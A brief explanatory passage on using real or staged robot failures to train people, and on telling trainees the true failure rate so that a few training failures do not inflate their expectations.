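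Real demonstrations are less practical when failures are rare, because a trainer might need hundreds of attempts to show one. Trainers could instead choose conditions they know cause failures, or stage a realistic failure as the Berlin researchers did. Staging a failure in training differs from secretly making a robot fail at work if trainees know that the exercise may include staged failures and nobody can get hurt.

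Trainers would also need to tell people how often such failures really happen. Someone who sees two failures in ten training tasks might expect the robot to fail 20 percent of the time, even if its real failure rate is 1 percent.
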